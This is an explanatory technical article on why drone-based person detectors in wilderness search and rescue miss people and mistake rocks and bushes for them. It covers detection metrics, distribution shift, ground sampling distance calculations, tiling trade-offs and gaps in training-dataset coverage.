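# Why person detectors misfire on aerial drone imagery: distribution shift, training-data coverage and false positives on natural shapes

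## What a person detector does and what changes when the camera is overhead

A person detector is a trained model that draws boxes around the people it finds in an image and gives each box a score. Search-and-rescue (SAR) teams, police forces and researchers use them on drone imagery because a few flights produce more images than anyone can inspect carefully. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes a detector that found 84.0% of the people in its test images. But on drone footage from the search for a hiker missing in Japan, it labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and routinely missed members of the search team.

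The program ran the same steps on both sets of pictures. Following a single photograph through those steps helps show how they can work well on one set and badly on another.

### From a photograph to a set of boxes

Most detectors take in images a few hundred pixels on a side, and a drone photograph is usually several thousand pixels wide, so the program first has to shrink the photograph or cut it up. YOLO, a family of fast detectors that many drone projects use, shrinks it by default. Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos (2021), in *Automatic Person Detection in Search and Rescue Operations Using Deep CNN Detectors*, set the network to 512 pixels, and it reduced each frame from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 512 × 288, which leaves about one pixel in fourteen. Tiling keeps the full resolution by cutting the photograph into squares and running the detector on each. Manzini and Murphy used tiles of 512 × 512 pixels.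 Tiling takes more computing time than shrinking, which matters on a small board that runs on the flight battery. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, needed 24 tiles, and so 24 runs of the network, for one 4K video frame that a single run covers after shrinking.

The detector is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide across the image. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos describe the usual design, in which a "backbone" turns the image into a map of these patterns and a "head" computes, for many places on the map, how person-like the pattern is and where the edges of the box should go. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions that may contain an object, then classify each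 region and correct its outline. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and RetinaNet locate and classify objects in a single step. They are faster and usually somewhat less accurate, though a YOLO model performed best in Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos's comparison.

A person detector scores many positions in each image. Venkat and Anjali's small network, for example, gives a score every four pixels, or about 20,000 scores for a 640 × 512 pixel thermal frame. In open country, nearly all of those positions show ground. If the network mistakes ground for a person at only one position in 20,000, it draws about one false box per frame on average.

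The detector ranks boxes by a score from 0 to 1. The share of boxes scored 0.8 that hold a person depends on the images and is not necessarily 80%. A detector whose only class is "person" has no category for rocks. Everything that is not a person counts as background, but a rock whose pattern scores high still gets a box.

A detector usually gives high scores to several neighbouring places on the same person, so one person ends up with a cluster of boxes. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. It then repeats this with the boxes that remain. Pyrrö, Naseri and Jung (2021), in *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection*, argue that this works poorly for searches when several people stand close together, because the program has to outline each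 tiny figure separately. Their detector draws one large box around each cluster of overlapping boxes and gives it the mean of the boxes' scores. Manzini and Murphy also merged overlapping boxes.

Last, the program discards every box that scores below a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a good value for one detector is a poor guide to the right value for another. Pyrrö and colleagues tried ten values between 0.05 and 0.5 and settled on 0.25 with non-maximum suppression and 0.05 with merging. Manzini and Murphy reviewed boxes above 0.5 from a hasty first version of their detector and above 0.6 from a version with more training.

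### Counting hits, misses and false positives

A false positive is a box above the threshold on something that is not a person. A miss is a person in the image with no box above the threshold. To count either, one needs a rule for when a box is "on" a person. The usual rule takes the detector's box A and the box B that a human annotator drew, and divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

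overlap = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Researchers call this intersection over union. It is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes, and benchmarks commonly require at least 0.5 for a detection to count as correct. This is strict for small boxes, because shifting a box sideways by a third of its width lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. In HERIDAL, a collection of aerial search images, the average person's box is about 60 pixels wide, so a third is 20 pixels, or about 40 centimetres on the ground. The narrowest box in Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos's images is 7 pixels wide, so with a shift of only three pixels, the detection counts as a false positive and the person as missed.

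Suppose a set of images contains 10 people, and a detector draws 12 boxes above the threshold. Eight of the boxes each mark a different person, the other four are false positives, and the two people without a box are misses. Precision is the share of boxes that are on people, 8/12 or 67%. Recall is the share of people the detector finds, 8/10 or 80%.

Precision and recall both change with the threshold. Ranked by score, the correct boxes among the 12 might come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 6th, 7th, 9th and 12th. A threshold just below the 7th box's score would then keep seven boxes, six of them correct, so precision would rise to 86% and recall would drop to 60%. Raising the threshold to just below the 4th box's score would bring precision to 100%, but the detector would miss six of the ten people.

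Average precision (AP) puts the whole range of thresholds into one number. In its simplest form, one notes the precision at each point in the ranking where a correct box turns up, adds these values and divides by the number of people, so that a person whom the detector never finds contributes zero. If the 12 boxes are all that the detector produced at any score, the example gives

AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/6 + 6/7 + 7/9 + 8/12) / 10 ≈ 0.71

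Benchmarks often smooth the precision values before averaging, which shifts the result slightly. AP50 is the AP when a box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and AP75 is the AP when it needs at least 0.75. The YOLO model that Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos trained on their search images reached an AP50 above 96% but an AP75 of only 71% on the same test images.

Pyrrö and colleagues think even an overlap of 0.5 is too strict for a search, where a ground team will walk to the spot anyway and needs its location only to within tens of metres. They propose an overlap of 0.0025 and let one box count for several people. When Manzini and Murphy scored their detector under both rules, the looser one raised precision from 78.6% to 82.8% and recall from 84.0% to 91.4%. The looser rule is reasonable for sending out a search party but useless for counting a crowd, since one box around five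 people counts as detecting all five.

Studies also differ in how they count duplicate detections. Most scoring schemes treat a second box on the same person as a false positive. Venkat and Anjali record it separately, and they count a detection as a hit when the centre of its box falls inside the true box after that box is widened by 1.5 pixels on each side. Anyone comparing detectors from two publications should check these rules and the threshold before the percentages. The threshold matters because an operator works at one threshold, not an average over all of them, but Manzini and Murphy found that authors in this field rarely report the one they used.

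### Training, pretraining and fine-tuning

Training starts from images on which people have drawn the true boxes. The program runs the network on a few images at a time, measures how far its scores and boxes are from the true ones, and adjusts the network's weights a little to reduce the error. YOLO11n, one of the smallest current members of its family, has 2.6 million weights. Venkat and Anjali trained it for up to 100 passes through the training images. As is usual, they also held back some images, called validation images, to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

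People fill so little of an aerial photograph that almost every place the network scores during training is an easy example of background. The small errors on thousands of these easy examples can add up to more than the large errors on a few people. Pyrrö and colleagues built on RetinaNet for this reason. It is trained with the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already gets right.

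Labelling training images is expensive. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 22 hours of work for every 1,000 objects outlined, and its dataset contains 2.5 million. Few drone projects can pay for that much labelling, so they start with a network that others have already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, most often COCO or ImageNet. This is called pretraining, and it helps because the filters for edges, textures and simple shapes carry over to most other kinds of picture. The project then fine-tunes the network by continuing to train it on its own, much smaller set of images.

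Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos say the second stage is needed because the large collections do not contain people seen from a bird's-eye view. They fine-tuned four COCO-pretrained detectors on drone images of city streets and on their own search scenes. Pyrrö and colleagues started from ImageNet and fine-tuned on HERIDAL. They also tried an intermediate stage on drone footage of a university campus, guessing that any aerial view would help. AP fell from 78.1% to 77.7%, and they dropped the extra stage. One trial with such a small change proves little, but it is a reason for caution about treating all aerial images as one kind.

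### What a person loses when seen from above

Seen from the ground, a standing person is a tall, narrow shape with a head and face at the top and two legs below. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *ForestPersons* that the standard ground-level datasets mostly show people this way, standing or walking in places where one expects to find them. A detector trained on these images learns to recognize that shape.

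When the camera is directly above a standing person, the head and shoulders hide the rest of the body, the face points to the side, and the upright outline shrinks to a rough oval. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists self-occlusion, where one part of the body hides another, and arbitrary rotation among the main difficulties of the aerial view. People in photographs taken from the ground are usually upright, but from above a body can point in any direction. Someone lying down does show head, trunk and legs to an overhead camera, but at any angle, and an injured person may lie with the limbs in positions not found in street photographs.

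A tilted camera shows more of a standing person than one pointing straight down. Researchers call the straight-down view nadir and the tilted view oblique. In *HIT-UAV*, Suo, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared thermal images taken from a height of 80 metres. They found that objects looked larger at a camera angle of 50 degrees than at 90 degrees (nadir) because more of their surface was in view. At 30 degrees, objects looked smaller again because many of them were far away. Search teams still have good reasons to use the nadir view. Pyrrö and colleagues point out that it keeps vegetation from hiding people and makes it easier to work out where a detection lies on the map.

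In the thermal images of Suo and colleagues, people are white blocks with no visible clothing or features. The human annotators used a "DontCare" label for objects they could not identify, some of which may have been people, and a detector has only the same pixels to work with. From overhead, a person is often just a small patch that differs from the ground in colour or warmth, and many other things on a hillside fit that description.

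### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift, sometimes called "domain shift", is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Nguyen and colleagues use the second term when they attribute the poor results of ground-level detectors on drone images to flying height and camera. For a person detector, it helps to distinguish two forms of shift, using x for what an image patch looks like and y for whether it shows a person.

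In one form of distribution shift, the range of appearances that people and background can have, p(x | y), changes. The overhead view changes how people look, and a new landscape changes the background, which can be just as harmful. Broyles, Hayner and Leung (2022) explain in *WiSARD* that even drone images from towns transfer poorly to wilderness, because towns are full of straight lines and sharply defined features and rough country has few of either. A detector trained on town images has therefore had no practice telling people from natural backgrounds such as scree.

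In the other form of distribution shift, people are rarer than in the test set. The base rate, p(y), has changed, though every person and every rock may look exactly as before. Recall stays the same because it depends only on images with people in them, but precision falls because empty images can only add false positives. This drop tends not to show up in test sets, because most of their images contain people, while most of the images a search drone records are empty. Every image in HERIDAL contains at least one person. Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos filmed about 35 minutes of video at 50 frames per second, roughly 100,000 frames, and picked out 1,981 with people in them.

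A real search usually involves both forms of shift, and they need different fixes. Better training images can help with unfamiliar ground or an unfamiliar angle, but people will still be rare in the search images, so the threshold has to be set using images where people are as rare as in those the operator will see. Measuring recall on a few images from the new place that are known to contain people helps tell the two apart, because rarity alone would not change recall.

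A good test result does not rule out either form. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes VisDrone, the most widely used set of drone images. The training and test pictures come from different locations but show similar scenarios, so a high score is evidence of how a detector will perform on another Chinese street, but very little evidence of how it will perform over a forest.

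### The image collections

Most results on this subject come from seven datasets. Each dataset's figures come from the team that made it, except that HERIDAL's come from Pyrrö and colleagues and VisDrone's flying heights come from Nguyen and colleagues. SARD is the set of search scenes that Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos filmed. A camera angle of 90 degrees means the camera points straight down.

| Collection | View | Setting | Size |
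|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Ground level, ordinary photographs | Everyday scenes from the photo site Flickr | 328,000 images; 2.5 million objects in 91 categories |
| VisDrone | Drone, mostly oblique, 30–100 m | Urban and suburban areas of 14 Chinese cities | 10,209 still images and 263 video clips; 10 categories |
| HERIDAL | Drone, nadir, 40–65 m | Mediterranean wilderness in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1,647 images; 3,229 people |
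| SARD | Drone, 45–90 degrees, 5–50 m | Roads, quarries, grass and woodland in Croatia, with actors posing as injured or exhausted | 1,981 images; 6,532 people |
| WiSARD | Drone, varied angles, 20–120 m | 12 places in Washington State, in all four seasons | 33,786 colour and 22,156 thermal images |
| HIT-UAV | Drone, thermal, 30–90 degrees, 60–130 m | Schools, car parks, roads and playgrounds | 2,898 images; people, cars and bicycles |
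| ForestPersons | Ground level, 1.5–2 m | Under forest canopy, with people standing, sitting or lying | 96,482 images; 204,078 people |

Kim and colleagues took the ForestPersons images with handheld and tripod-mounted cameras to imitate very small drones flying between tree trunks. The dataset covers a kind of search that the high-altitude collections leave out, and its camera height is close to that of an ordinary photograph.

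The three collections that show wilderness from above, HERIDAL, SARD and WiSARD, hold about 37,000 colour images in total, roughly a ninth of COCO. That count overstates how varied the images are. Broyles and colleagues built WiSARD from every sixth frame of 30-frame-per-second video, so five of its images can come from the same second of the same flight, and the whole collection comes from 12 places in one American state.

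## Working out how many pixels a person covers

A detector can use only the detail in the image its network receives, so the first thing to check when one fails is how many pixels a person covers in that image. The calculation needs the flying height, the lens's field of view and the image width in pixels. It takes a minute and can show that a flight plan will not work before anyone labels a picture or trains a model.

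### Ground sampling distance

Ground sampling distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down,

ground sampling distance = 2 × height × tan(half the horizontal field of view) ÷ image width in pixels

Height × tan(half the field of view) is the distance on the ground from the point under the drone to the side edge of the picture. Doubling it gives the full width of ground in view, and dividing that by the number of pixels across the picture gives the width of ground each pixel covers.

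At a height of 117 m, a camera with an assumed horizontal field of view of 70 degrees covers about 164 m of ground from side to side (2 × 117 m × tan 35°). In a video frame 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel therefore covers about 4.3 cm. A standing person seen from directly above measures roughly 0.5 m across the shoulders and 0.3 m from chest to back, or about 12 by 7 pixels in a frame of 8.3 million. If the program then shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, a common detector input, each pixel covers 26 cm and the person covers about 2 by 1 pixels.

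A camera's pixel count alone is a poor guide to how many pixels a person covers. In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) filmed mannequins with a 1,920-pixel-wide camera and a 120-degree lens, and real people with a 1,304-pixel-wide camera and a lens of about 45 degrees. Pointed straight down from 50 m, the first camera would cover roughly 9 cm of ground per pixel and the second about 3 cm, because the first camera's lens takes in an area about four times as wide.

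Another easy mistake is to put the diagonal field of view into the formula instead of the horizontal one. *Towards Active Vision with UAVs in Marine Search and Rescue*, by Li, Taipalmaa and colleagues, gives a field of view of 83 degrees for a lens equivalent to 24 mm on a 35 mm camera. That is close to the diagonal field of view of such a lens, and the horizontal one is only about 74 degrees. Using 83 degrees would overstate the ground sampling distance by about 17%.

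The height must be measured from the ground being filmed, but drones often report height above the take-off point. If a drone takes off from a ridge and flies 60 m above it, the drone is 120 m above a valley floor that lies 60 m below the ridge, and a person there is half as wide in pixels as the pilot expects. For hilly country, *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) recommends dividing the search area into patches of roughly level ground and flying over each one at a height set for that patch, but adds that this does not work on cliffs.

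### Standing and lying people at different camera angles

To estimate how much more of a standing person a tilted camera shows, treat the body as a simple box:

apparent height ≈ body height × cos(angle below horizontal) + body depth × sin(the same angle)

At 0 degrees the image shows a standing person's full height, and at 90 degrees it shows only their depth. For a person lying with head or feet towards the camera, body length is multiplied by the sine of the angle and depth by the cosine. The table uses a person 1.7 m tall and 0.3 m deep. Its pixel figures are for the centre of the full-resolution frame in the example above, with the drone still at 117 m.

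| Camera angle below horizontal | Standing person | Person lying along the line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 1.62 m, 19 pixels | 1.11 m, 13 pixels |
| 60 degrees | 1.11 m, 23 pixels | 1.62 m, 33 pixels |
| 90 degrees (nadir) | 0.30 m, 7 pixels | 1.70 m, 40 pixels |

The pixel figures peak at a different angle from the figures in metres because a tilted camera looks at ground further away. The distance to the centre of the picture is the height divided by the sine of the angle, which is 234 m at 30 degrees and 135 m at 60. As the camera tilts up from straight down, a standing person therefore covers more pixels at first, then fewer at shallow angles, the same pattern that Suo and colleagues saw in their thermal images. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports foreshortening on a test flight at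 50 degrees, where people looked "shorter and more squashed" than at eye level. The formula puts their apparent height at about 1.3 m.

A person lying on the ground covers the most pixels when seen from straight above (the nadir view), at about 40 by 12 pixels. That is nearly six times the area of a standing person seen from the same position. Someone lying across the line of sight stays 1.7 m wide at every camera angle but is only 0.5 to 0.6 m high in the picture. Because an injured or exhausted person is often on the ground, the nadir view suits a search better than you would expect from the figures for a standing person.

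Extra pixels help only if the detector has been trained on similar poses and camera angles. Shen and colleagues ran COCO-trained detectors on people standing, kneeling and lying face down, filmed from 15 to 50 m, and the detectors did far better on the standing ones. About 85% of the people in COCO are standing. Murphy and Manzini likewise warn that a model trained on nadir images may fail on oblique ones, so tilting the camera to gain pixels may not improve detection.

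### How many pixels are enough

Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, turn the ground-sampling formula round to find the narrowest image that will do. An object of area A on the ground covers A ÷ (ground sampling distance)² pixels. If it needs at least N pixels, then

image width ≥ 2 × height × tan(half the field of view) × √(N ÷ A)

The calculation uses 80 pixels for N, a figure from earlier work, and assumes a person measures 0.3 by 1.6 m, or 0.48 m². With the 70-degree lens at 117 m, the image must then be at least 2,115 pixels wide. But 0.48 m² fits someone lying down or seen from the side. Someone standing directly below the drone covers only 0.15 m², which raises the required width to about 3,780 pixels, almost the full width of a 4K frame.

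The same rule sets a maximum height for any detector that shrinks its frames to 640 pixels. With this lens, a lying person covers at least 80 pixels up to a height of about 35 m, and a standing person up to about 20 m. Sarmah and colleagues used 640-pixel inputs and report nearly complete detection between 16 and 25 m. That fits the rule, but they flew over one campus and do not give counts of people found and missed.

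Measurements in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) roughly support the 80-pixel figure. The paper plots recall against the size of objects in the network's input, where size is the square root of a box's width times its height. The detector found a quarter of objects at 5.6 pixels, half at 8.7 and three quarters at 14.3. An object that just meets Ahmed and Pizarro's 80-pixel minimum has a size of 8.9 pixels, so it has about an even chance of detection on this curve. The standing person at 117 m has a size of about 9 pixels at full resolution and 1.5 after shrinking. The curve comes from VisDrone's street scenes and pools vehicles with people, so it is only a rough guide to detecting people on a hillside.

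Small objects are also harder to detect for reasons other than their size. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Recall was only 0.71 for naturally small objects shown at the same size as the degraded ones. The team suggests that small objects in these scenes are often partly hidden or in crowds. Flying lower or buying a sharper camera captures more pixels per person but may not solve these other problems.

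### One site filmed from four heights

Venkat and Anjali tested several ways of feeding the same frames to a detector. A pilot filmed a trail and the edge of a wood while one person walked the trail. The camera pointed down and recorded frames 3,840 pixels wide. The detector was YOLO11n, which they had trained on HERIDAL, with no images from this site or camera. Their November 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and their company, Numberz.ai, funded the work.

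A sample counted as a success when one of the detector's 16 highest-scoring points in the frame lay within 25 cm of the walker. This is more lenient than recall at a working threshold, because a frame with one person in view can count as a success even when most of the 16 points are on gravel and bushes.

The table gives the share of samples in which the walker was among the top 16, and the length in pixels of the walker's longer side in the network's input. Venkat and Anjali give no field of view, so the pixel lengths here are calculated for the assumed 70-degree lens. The last column gives the best result from a detector with unchanged COCO weights, across all the ways they fed it the frames.

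| Height (samples) | 24 full-resolution tiles | Whole frame at 1,280 pixels | Whole frame at 640 pixels | COCO weights, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m (109) | 12 px, 91.7% | 4 px, 89.0% | 2 px, 1.8% | 15.6% |
| 89.2 m (8) | 15 px, 87.5% | 5 px, 50.0% | 3 px, 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 60.3 m (26) | 23 px, 50.0% | 8 px, 46.2% | 4 px, 23.1% | 17.9% |
| 9.3 m (52) | 147 px, 3.8% | 49 px, 17.3% | 25 px, 69.2% | 88.5% |

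At 117.5 m, the same trained network succeeded on 2 of 109 samples when it received shrunken frames and on 100 when it received tiles. Shrinking had removed nearly all of the person's pixels. The 25 cm rule made the shrunken frames even harder, because each of their pixels spans about 25 cm.

At 9.3 m the order reversed, and the tiled version found the walker in 2 of 52 samples. Tile borders explain little of this, because six 640-pixel tiles span the frame exactly and a border would cut through a randomly placed 147-pixel person in only about one frame in five. The size of people in the training images is a better explanation. HERIDAL photographs are 4,000 pixels wide and YOLO11n received them at 800, so an average box of 64 pixels shrank to about 13. The network learned to find people of that size, but the person in the tiles was more than ten times as large.

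The results for the COCO weights support this reading. They did best at 9.3 m, finding the walker 88.5% of the time in full-resolution windows cut around places that a smaller detector had picked out. With windows chosen the same way, the HERIDAL-trained network found the walker 28.2% of the time. COCO's photographs contain many large figures and few tiny ones, and above 60 m the COCO weights never passed 18%. Shen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned a COCO-trained detector on small figures filmed from a drone, which improved the detector at height but made it considerably worse at close range.

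Murphy and Manzini conclude that a team should fly at the height where a person covers as many pixels as in the training images. To match HERIDAL's roughly 2 cm of ground per pixel, a drone with a 70-degree lens and images 3,840 pixels wide has to fly at about 55 m.

Pixel size does not explain every figure in the table. With the frame at 1,280 pixels, the walker at 117.5 m was only about 4 pixels long, yet the detector ranked the walker in its top 16 in 89% of samples. Results were worse at the lower heights, where the walker was larger. One likely reason is that the walker wore red on bright gravel, so even a few pixels stood out. The background may also have changed along the trail, and the 89.2 m figures rest on only eight samples. All the samples come from one person on one afternoon, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 109 samples carry much less information than 109 separate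 people would.

On a second day, Venkat and Anjali filmed someone keeping still in ordinary earth-toned clothes. This person lay in the open at 117 m (51 samples), sat against a tree at 90 m (44 samples) and lay half under the canopy at 60 m (64 samples). Across these clips, the best YOLO11n setting had the person in its top 16 between 0 and 7.5% of the time. The person lying in the open would have covered several times as many pixels as the walker in red, so pixel count cannot explain why the rate for that clip was so far below the walker's 91.7%.

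Clothing probably explains much of it. When the still person put on a bright vest, the best settings reached 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m, although neither detector passed 33% at 117 m. Some of these groups have as few as five samples, and pose, height and cover changed together between clips, so the test cannot show how much each one contributed. It does show that a detector can miss someone in brown on a flight planned to provide enough pixels for a person in red.

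### What tiling buys and what it costs

Tiling raised overall accuracy but slowed detection when Ahmed and Pizarro tested a small YOLO model on *SeaDronesSee*, a collection of drone images of swimmers and boats in open water. They measured AP50 averaged over the object classes. With each image shrunk to 640 pixels, the model scored 0.35 at 7 frames per second. With overlapping 640-pixel tiles, it scored 0.62 but ran at only 0.6 frames per second. Tiling also lowered AP50 for medium-sized objects from 0.88 to 0.75, and for large ones from 1.00 to 0.91.

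Large objects are harder to detect when tile borders cut them into pieces. Overlapping the tiles helps, since an object cut by one tile may lie whole inside the next, but it can also produce false positives. In an example from Becker and colleagues, one tile shows a whole object and its neighbour shows part of it. The two predicted boxes overlap by 0.41. Non-maximum suppression is set to delete overlaps of 0.5 or more, so it keeps both boxes, and the second counts as a false positive. They found an excess of false positives near tile borders. The excess disappeared when they gave less weight to predictions near tile edges and merged the network's raw outputs before drawing boxes.

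Tiling also gives the network far more background to score, because a frame 3,840 pixels wide has 36 times as many pixels as the same frame shrunk to 640. Rocks gain as much detail as people do, so a stone that was part of one grey pixel becomes a separate rounded shape. The test over the trail doesn't show most of this problem, because the list stopped at 16 detections however many others there were.

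*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) gives a measured example, though its targets were small drones in the air. Tiling raised AP50 for the smallest targets from 0.133 to 0.312 and cut the share the detector missed by 30 percentage points, but the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are wrong, rose from 0.235 to 0.426 when counted by image. The numbers may differ for people against hillsides, but the reason for expecting more false positives is the same.

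Running the network once on a larger version of the whole image often gains pixels with less computation than tiling. In Venkat and Anjali's test at 117.5 m, a single 1,280-pixel input took as much computation as four standard runs and found the walker almost as often as 24 tiles did. Becker and colleagues compared the two approaches much more thoroughly, with eight YOLO models on VisDrone. Every model they could train at 2,048 pixels did better with one run at that size than with a 1,280-pixel run plus tiles and ordinary box merging. The single run scored 1.8 to 3.1 points higher on held-out test images, in AP averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. For one small model, a 2,048-pixel run took 9.6 milliseconds on a fast desktop graphics card. Adding tiles raised the time to 50.8 milliseconds and, with ordinary merging, slightly lowered the test score.

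Tiles did help on DOTA, a collection of satellite and aerial images several thousand pixels wide, where they raised the same small model's AP50 about 3 points above its 2,048-pixel run. VisDrone images are typically about 1,360 pixels wide, so a 2,048-pixel input already contains all their detail, but shrinking DOTA images to that size discards much of theirs. The team could not train at 3,072 pixels on either collection because their graphics card ran out of memory.

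A 4,000-pixel search photograph is closer to DOTA in width, though it holds far fewer objects. The sensible order is to work out the input width needed to detect a person, run the detector once on the whole image if the hardware can handle that width, and tile only if it can't. The detector should also be trained on people at the pixel size they will have in use, since the tiled network at 9.3 m had more than enough pixels and still failed.

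### Misses and false positives over water

Li and colleagues measured how errors change with camera height in 458 photographs of people swimming and standing in a Finnish lake, as a step towards searches at sea. They retrained YOLOv3, an older YOLO model, on three quarters of the photographs at a time and tested it on the rest. They divided the photographs at random, so the training and test photographs show the same beach, which makes the test easy.

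Below 60 m, more than 98.8% of boxes with a score above 0.5 were on people. Above 90 m, 83.3% of boxes were correct, so about one in six was a false positive. Li and colleagues do not say whether the 83.3% figure also excludes boxes scoring below 0.5. If it includes them, they account for part of the difference. Scores also fell with height, so a threshold chosen on low flights would discard more of the correct boxes on high ones.

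The share of people the detector missed depended heavily on the matching rule. When a box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.5, the detector missed more than half of the people. It often boxed the churned water around a swimmer rather than the swimmer. When any box within 100 pixels counted as a match, the detector missed fewer than 10% at every height.

That second rule becomes looser as the drone climbs. With this camera, 100 pixels span about 0.75 m of water from 20 m up and about 4.5 m from 120 m. A rescue boat could work with either distance, but the looser rule may hide an increase in misses at height. At 90 m, a swimmer's head, about 20 cm wide, would be only 6 pixels across in the original photograph. There is stronger evidence that false positives increase with height, and those errors appeared in good weather over mostly still water, a much plainer background than a rocky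 hillside.

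## Checking what the training images cover

If a person covers enough pixels and the detector still fails, the next step is to check its training images. The detector has not been trained on any camera angle, landscape or style of clothing that those images leave out. The check involves listing the conditions expected on the flights, looking for them in the training images, and noting which are missing. It takes a few hours and no computing.

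Manzini and Murphy did a quick check of this kind during the search in Japan. They rejected SARD because its heights, camera angles and poses were too different from what the drones were filming. They rejected WiSARD because only its makers had tested a detector on it. They chose HERIDAL, which matched the task only in part, because other researchers had studied it.

### A coverage table for a search of dense forest

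The table below compares HERIDAL with that search. Most of the HERIDAL entries come from Pyrrö and colleagues. Kim and colleagues list HERIDAL as having no labels for pose or for how much of each person is hidden. The remarks on clothing and open ground come from Manzini and Murphy and describe the three main search collections as a group.

| Property | HERIDAL | Search of dense forest in Japan | Result |
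|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Straight down | Straight down over river beds, farmland and trails; oblique below the treeline | Gap on the low flights |
| Ground sampling distance | About 2 cm per pixel | Varies widely with height, slope and image size | Gap on some flights |
| Terrain | Mediterranean wilderness | Mountains with dense tree cover | Gap |
| Season | Not stated | Spring | Unknown |
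| Pose | No labels | Any pose for the missing hiker; searchers on foot | Unknown |
| Clothing | Often bright and clean | Possibly muddy | Gap |
| Concealment | No labels; people often in the open | Branches and canopy | Gap |
| Sensor | Colour photographs, mostly 4,000 × 3,000 pixels | Colour photographs and video frames in several sizes | Small gap |
| Backgrounds without people | At least one person in every image | Nearly every frame | Gap |

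Drone teams could see little from above dense trees, so they flew below the treeline and filmed at a slant, keeping the high, straight-down flights for open ground. Manzini and Murphy worked mostly on the high flights, where the camera angle does match HERIDAL's, so the angle is unlikely to explain all of the boxes on rocks and branches.

The third column would be different for another forest search. Venkat and Anjali summarise a police search in which the camera was about 300 m up and each pixel covered 4 cm of ground. A YOLOv12 detector failed on those images, in which a person 60 pixels wide in HERIDAL would be 30 pixels wide.

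Published descriptions of datasets are short and sometimes conflict, so it helps to look at the images themselves. Kim and colleagues give HERIDAL's environment as "Forest", and a team that relied on that one word would mark the terrain as covered. *NOMAD* (2023), which presents a newer dataset for emergency response, describes SARD as covering diverse weather, while *AegisBench* (2026) describes SARD and HERIDAL as filmed in calm, clear, well-lit conditions.

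Labelling a random sample of the people in the images by hand can settle the "unknown" entries. Suppose none of 200 sampled people is lying down. If 1.5% of all the people in the collection were lying down, this would happen only about one time in twenty (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true share is therefore probably below 1.5%, which in HERIDAL means fewer than about 50 people.

Coverage depends on the number of separate places as well as the number of people. After Venkat and Anjali removed duplicate images from one release of HERIDAL and merged place codes that referred to the same place, 15 locations remained, and one of them contained 1,312 of the 3,091 people (42%). A pose or type of ground that appears hundreds of times may therefore come from a single location.

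HERIDAL's photographs contain plenty of empty ground because the people in them are so small. Cutting one photograph into 512-pixel tiles gives 48 tiles, and with about two people per photograph, more than 40 tiles usually show only ground. But the collection lacks ground from places like the search area, and a detector that was not trained on Japanese undergrowth may draw boxes on it.

### What search collections leave out

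Manzini and Murphy argue that SARD, HERIDAL and WiSARD often show people who do not look or behave like lost people. Many wear bright, clean clothes, although searchers often find missing people covered in mud and dirt. Some hold drone controllers, presumably because they were flying the drone. Many are on trails or in the open, while lost people tend to seek shelter and move downhill.

Each of these habits gives a detector an easy cue that will be missing in a real search. If most people in the training images are patches of saturated colour, the network can find most of them by learning to detect saturated colour. Manzini and Murphy did not test this by changing the clothing and retraining, but one of their detector's mistakes is consistent with it. The detector sometimes labelled the coloured fringes that a lens produces near the edge of a photograph as people, and Manzini and Murphy suspect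 the red and green tint was the cause. The trail test in the previous section is also consistent with this explanation, because a HERIDAL-trained detector often found the walker in red and almost never found a still person in earth tones.

The criticism does not apply to every image. Pyrrö and colleagues print a HERIDAL photograph to show how hard it is to spot people without distinctive colours. They also report that, to cover realistic cases, HERIDAL's makers worked with a Croatian search team and used statistics on lost people compiled by R. J. Koester. Manzini and Murphy cite Koester's book on lost people for their points about mud and shelter. The disagreement is about how well the staged scenes match what is known about lost people.

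Manzini and Murphy found that collections often leave out backpacks, clothing and other traces of people, or deliberately include them as examples of background. Training on a backpack labelled as background lowers the detector's score for similar backpacks, including one dropped by a lost hiker. Measured precision would improve, but a search team would lose a clue. The team has to decide before training whether to draw boxes around belongings, and a separate "belongings" class would keep them out of the person count.

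*NOMAD* mainly stresses that none of the earlier aerial search datasets dealt with people partly hidden behind something. It also argues that HERIDAL and SARD have too little variety in their surroundings. A detector used in forest searches needs training images that cover both hidden people and varied surroundings.

### From the ground to the air

Nguyen and colleagues collected two comparisons of detectors' performance on ground-level and aerial photographs. The AP50 of Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages, was 50% lower on VisDrone than on COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of ordinary photographs. Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 30% lower on TinyPerson, a collection of images of distant people, many of them on crowded beaches.

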